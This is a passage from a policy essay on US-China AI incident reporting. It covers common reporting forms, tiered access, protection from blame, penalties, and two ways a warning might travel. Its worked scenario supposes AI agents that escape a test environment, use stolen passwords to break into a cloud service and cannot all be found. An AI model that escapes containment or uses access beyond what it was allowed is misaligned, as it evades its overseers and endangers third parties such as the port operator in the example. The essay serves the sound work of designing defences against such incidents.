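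Reporting to a government avoids much of the competition problem, but in the United States it is largely voluntary at the federal level. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release and rules out compulsory licensing. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearing house for AI cybersecurity. If companies chose to take part, the Treasury could therefore have both the domestic reports and the channel to Beijing.

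Tanner and colleagues note that the order makes the Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency the leads on early access. A Chinese laboratory would have good reason to worry that a report sent to Washington would reach American spies, just as American companies worry about China's industry ministry.

Sharing is difficult even inside one country. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The two companies answer to the same courts and would have been testing products that anyone could already use.

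### Rules that any of these bodies would need

The first rule concerns the common reporting form, which Elmgren and Koh suggest building from existing templates, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. A short version could have fields for when the incident began, whether the system is still running, what it has reached, how sure the sender is and what the recipient should do now. Fixed answers, like the digits in a weather code, would avoid the need for translation. The form should also distinguish "none" from "not yet known", since an empty box for casualties could mean either.

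Elmgren and Koh would count an event only if it endangered life or property and called for an "urgent large-scale response", a threshold most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not meet. They also want regular non-emergency messages to keep the channel in use.

Tiered access would let members share more information at lower risk. Every member might receive a basic warning, while affected companies would get the signs of an intrusion and a few vetted testers would learn how a model had escaped. Each tier needs its own staff and storage, and a member that gets only the bottom tier may wonder what it is missing.

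Protection from blame is harder to design. Companies will report more if the recipients promise not to use a report to impose sanctions, bring charges or win customers. But the promise should cover only the report, not the accident itself. Otherwise a reckless company could escape responsibility by filing a report, and an organisation might lose the right to compensation for damage the company's models did to its computers.

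Letting companies submit reports directly saves time and involves people who understand the event. Governments will dislike it, because a company could disclose a flaw in the power grid or start a diplomatic argument before any official has read the message. A workable compromise might let companies send the bare warning at once, with a copy to their government, and leave the details for officials to review.

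None of the candidate institutions provides for serious penalties. A body could publish a list of members whose reports were late, or cut off a member that withheld reports. It should cut off only the detailed tiers of information, as WMO members could do with "additional" data under Resolution 40. Withholding an urgent warning would punish the people in danger, including some in other countries.

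### One report through two designs

Suppose an engineer at an American company discovers that a group of AI agents has left a test environment and used stolen passwords to enter a cloud service. The company has lost track of some of the agents, and the service's other customers include the operator of cranes at a Chinese port.

Through a bilateral channel with the hosts that Elmgren and Koh suggest, the report might travel like this:

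1. The company spends the morning working out what has happened. It has no federal duty to call Washington, but it calls CAISI anyway, because it already has a testing agreement with the centre.
2. CAISI's engineers understand the report but have no authority to send it abroad. They pass it to the State Department, which consults the White House and the intelligence agencies.
3. The State Department sends Beijing a short text that names the cloud service, describes the signs of an intrusion and says that the escape was an accident.
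4. The Chinese foreign ministry forwards it to the Cyberspace Administration, which contacts the port. If the port has already noticed and reported the intruder, officials may be investigating a suspected attack by the time the text arrives.
5. Beijing asks how the agents got out. The company refuses to explain, and the exchange ends.

The warning is most likely to stall at the second step. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a structure that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and diplomacy. Each additional office that has to pass the warning on also makes it less likely to get through. If there are five offices and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on in time, the chance that it gets through is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Raising that to 80 per cent would require each office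 to be about 96 per cent reliable.

Now suppose that the company can report directly to the clearing house in Singapore:

1. Its lawyers check whether the form contains anything that needs an export licence. They also ask which competitors will read it. If nobody has settled these questions beforehand, the report stalls here.
2. The clearing house removes the company's name and sends the warning to all its members. Nobody has to know that a Chinese port is at risk.
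3. Chinese officials learn that a model has escaped from somewhere. They cannot tell whether it is the one in the port's computers, or whether a government sent it.
4. Washington hears at the same moment as Beijing and objects. It insists on reviewing future reports before they leave the country, which brings back the delay in the first design.
5. Three months later the company files a full account. The clearing house notices that it resembles an accident at a Chinese laboratory and sends both companies, and everyone else, the lesson they have in common.

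There is good reason to send urgent warnings between governments and to include the company's name, which might persuade Beijing that it is not under attack. A clearing house could handle the slower study of causes, where removing the name works well. Both arrangements depend on the company reporting the incident.

### Starting small

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the US-China dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical good practice. It would cover cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. Each delegation should include both senior officials and technical experts. Engineers can compare test methods without having to agree on which country is ahead, and they learn whom to call when something goes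 wrong.

The seismologists practiced for years on harmless earthquake data, which is some support for starting this way. Elmgren and Koh also argue against waiting until both countries have good domestic reporting, because by then it may be too late.

One objection is that an exchange designed to offend nobody may never carry important information. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the first official talks "modest", and a year and a half later the US and Chinese governments still had no definition of an incident. Officials can also cite regular meetings as proof that they are dealing with the problem.

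The repeated-sharing model partly supports this objection. When each side gained 10 a round and gave up 2, a side that hid one item stood to lose future exchange worth about 65. Suppose that in a harmless exchange each side gains only 1 a round and gives up 0.1. With the same discounting and delay before discovery, the loss is about 7. A government would then hide any finding if it would lose more than 7 by disclosing it, so the harmless exchange would give it little reason to share a dangerous one.

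The seismologists got round this by making their later trials more demanding. An AI exchange could set a similar timetable. Both sides would send test messages in the first months, then each would share a past accident that the other could check, and then a current one. If either government refused the second step, both would at least know early that the exchange was not going to grow.

Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and only then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have begun with the alerts instead. That is defensible because a warning can be useful before either side can verify much, but the country that receives the first real warning may have to believe it on very little evidence.
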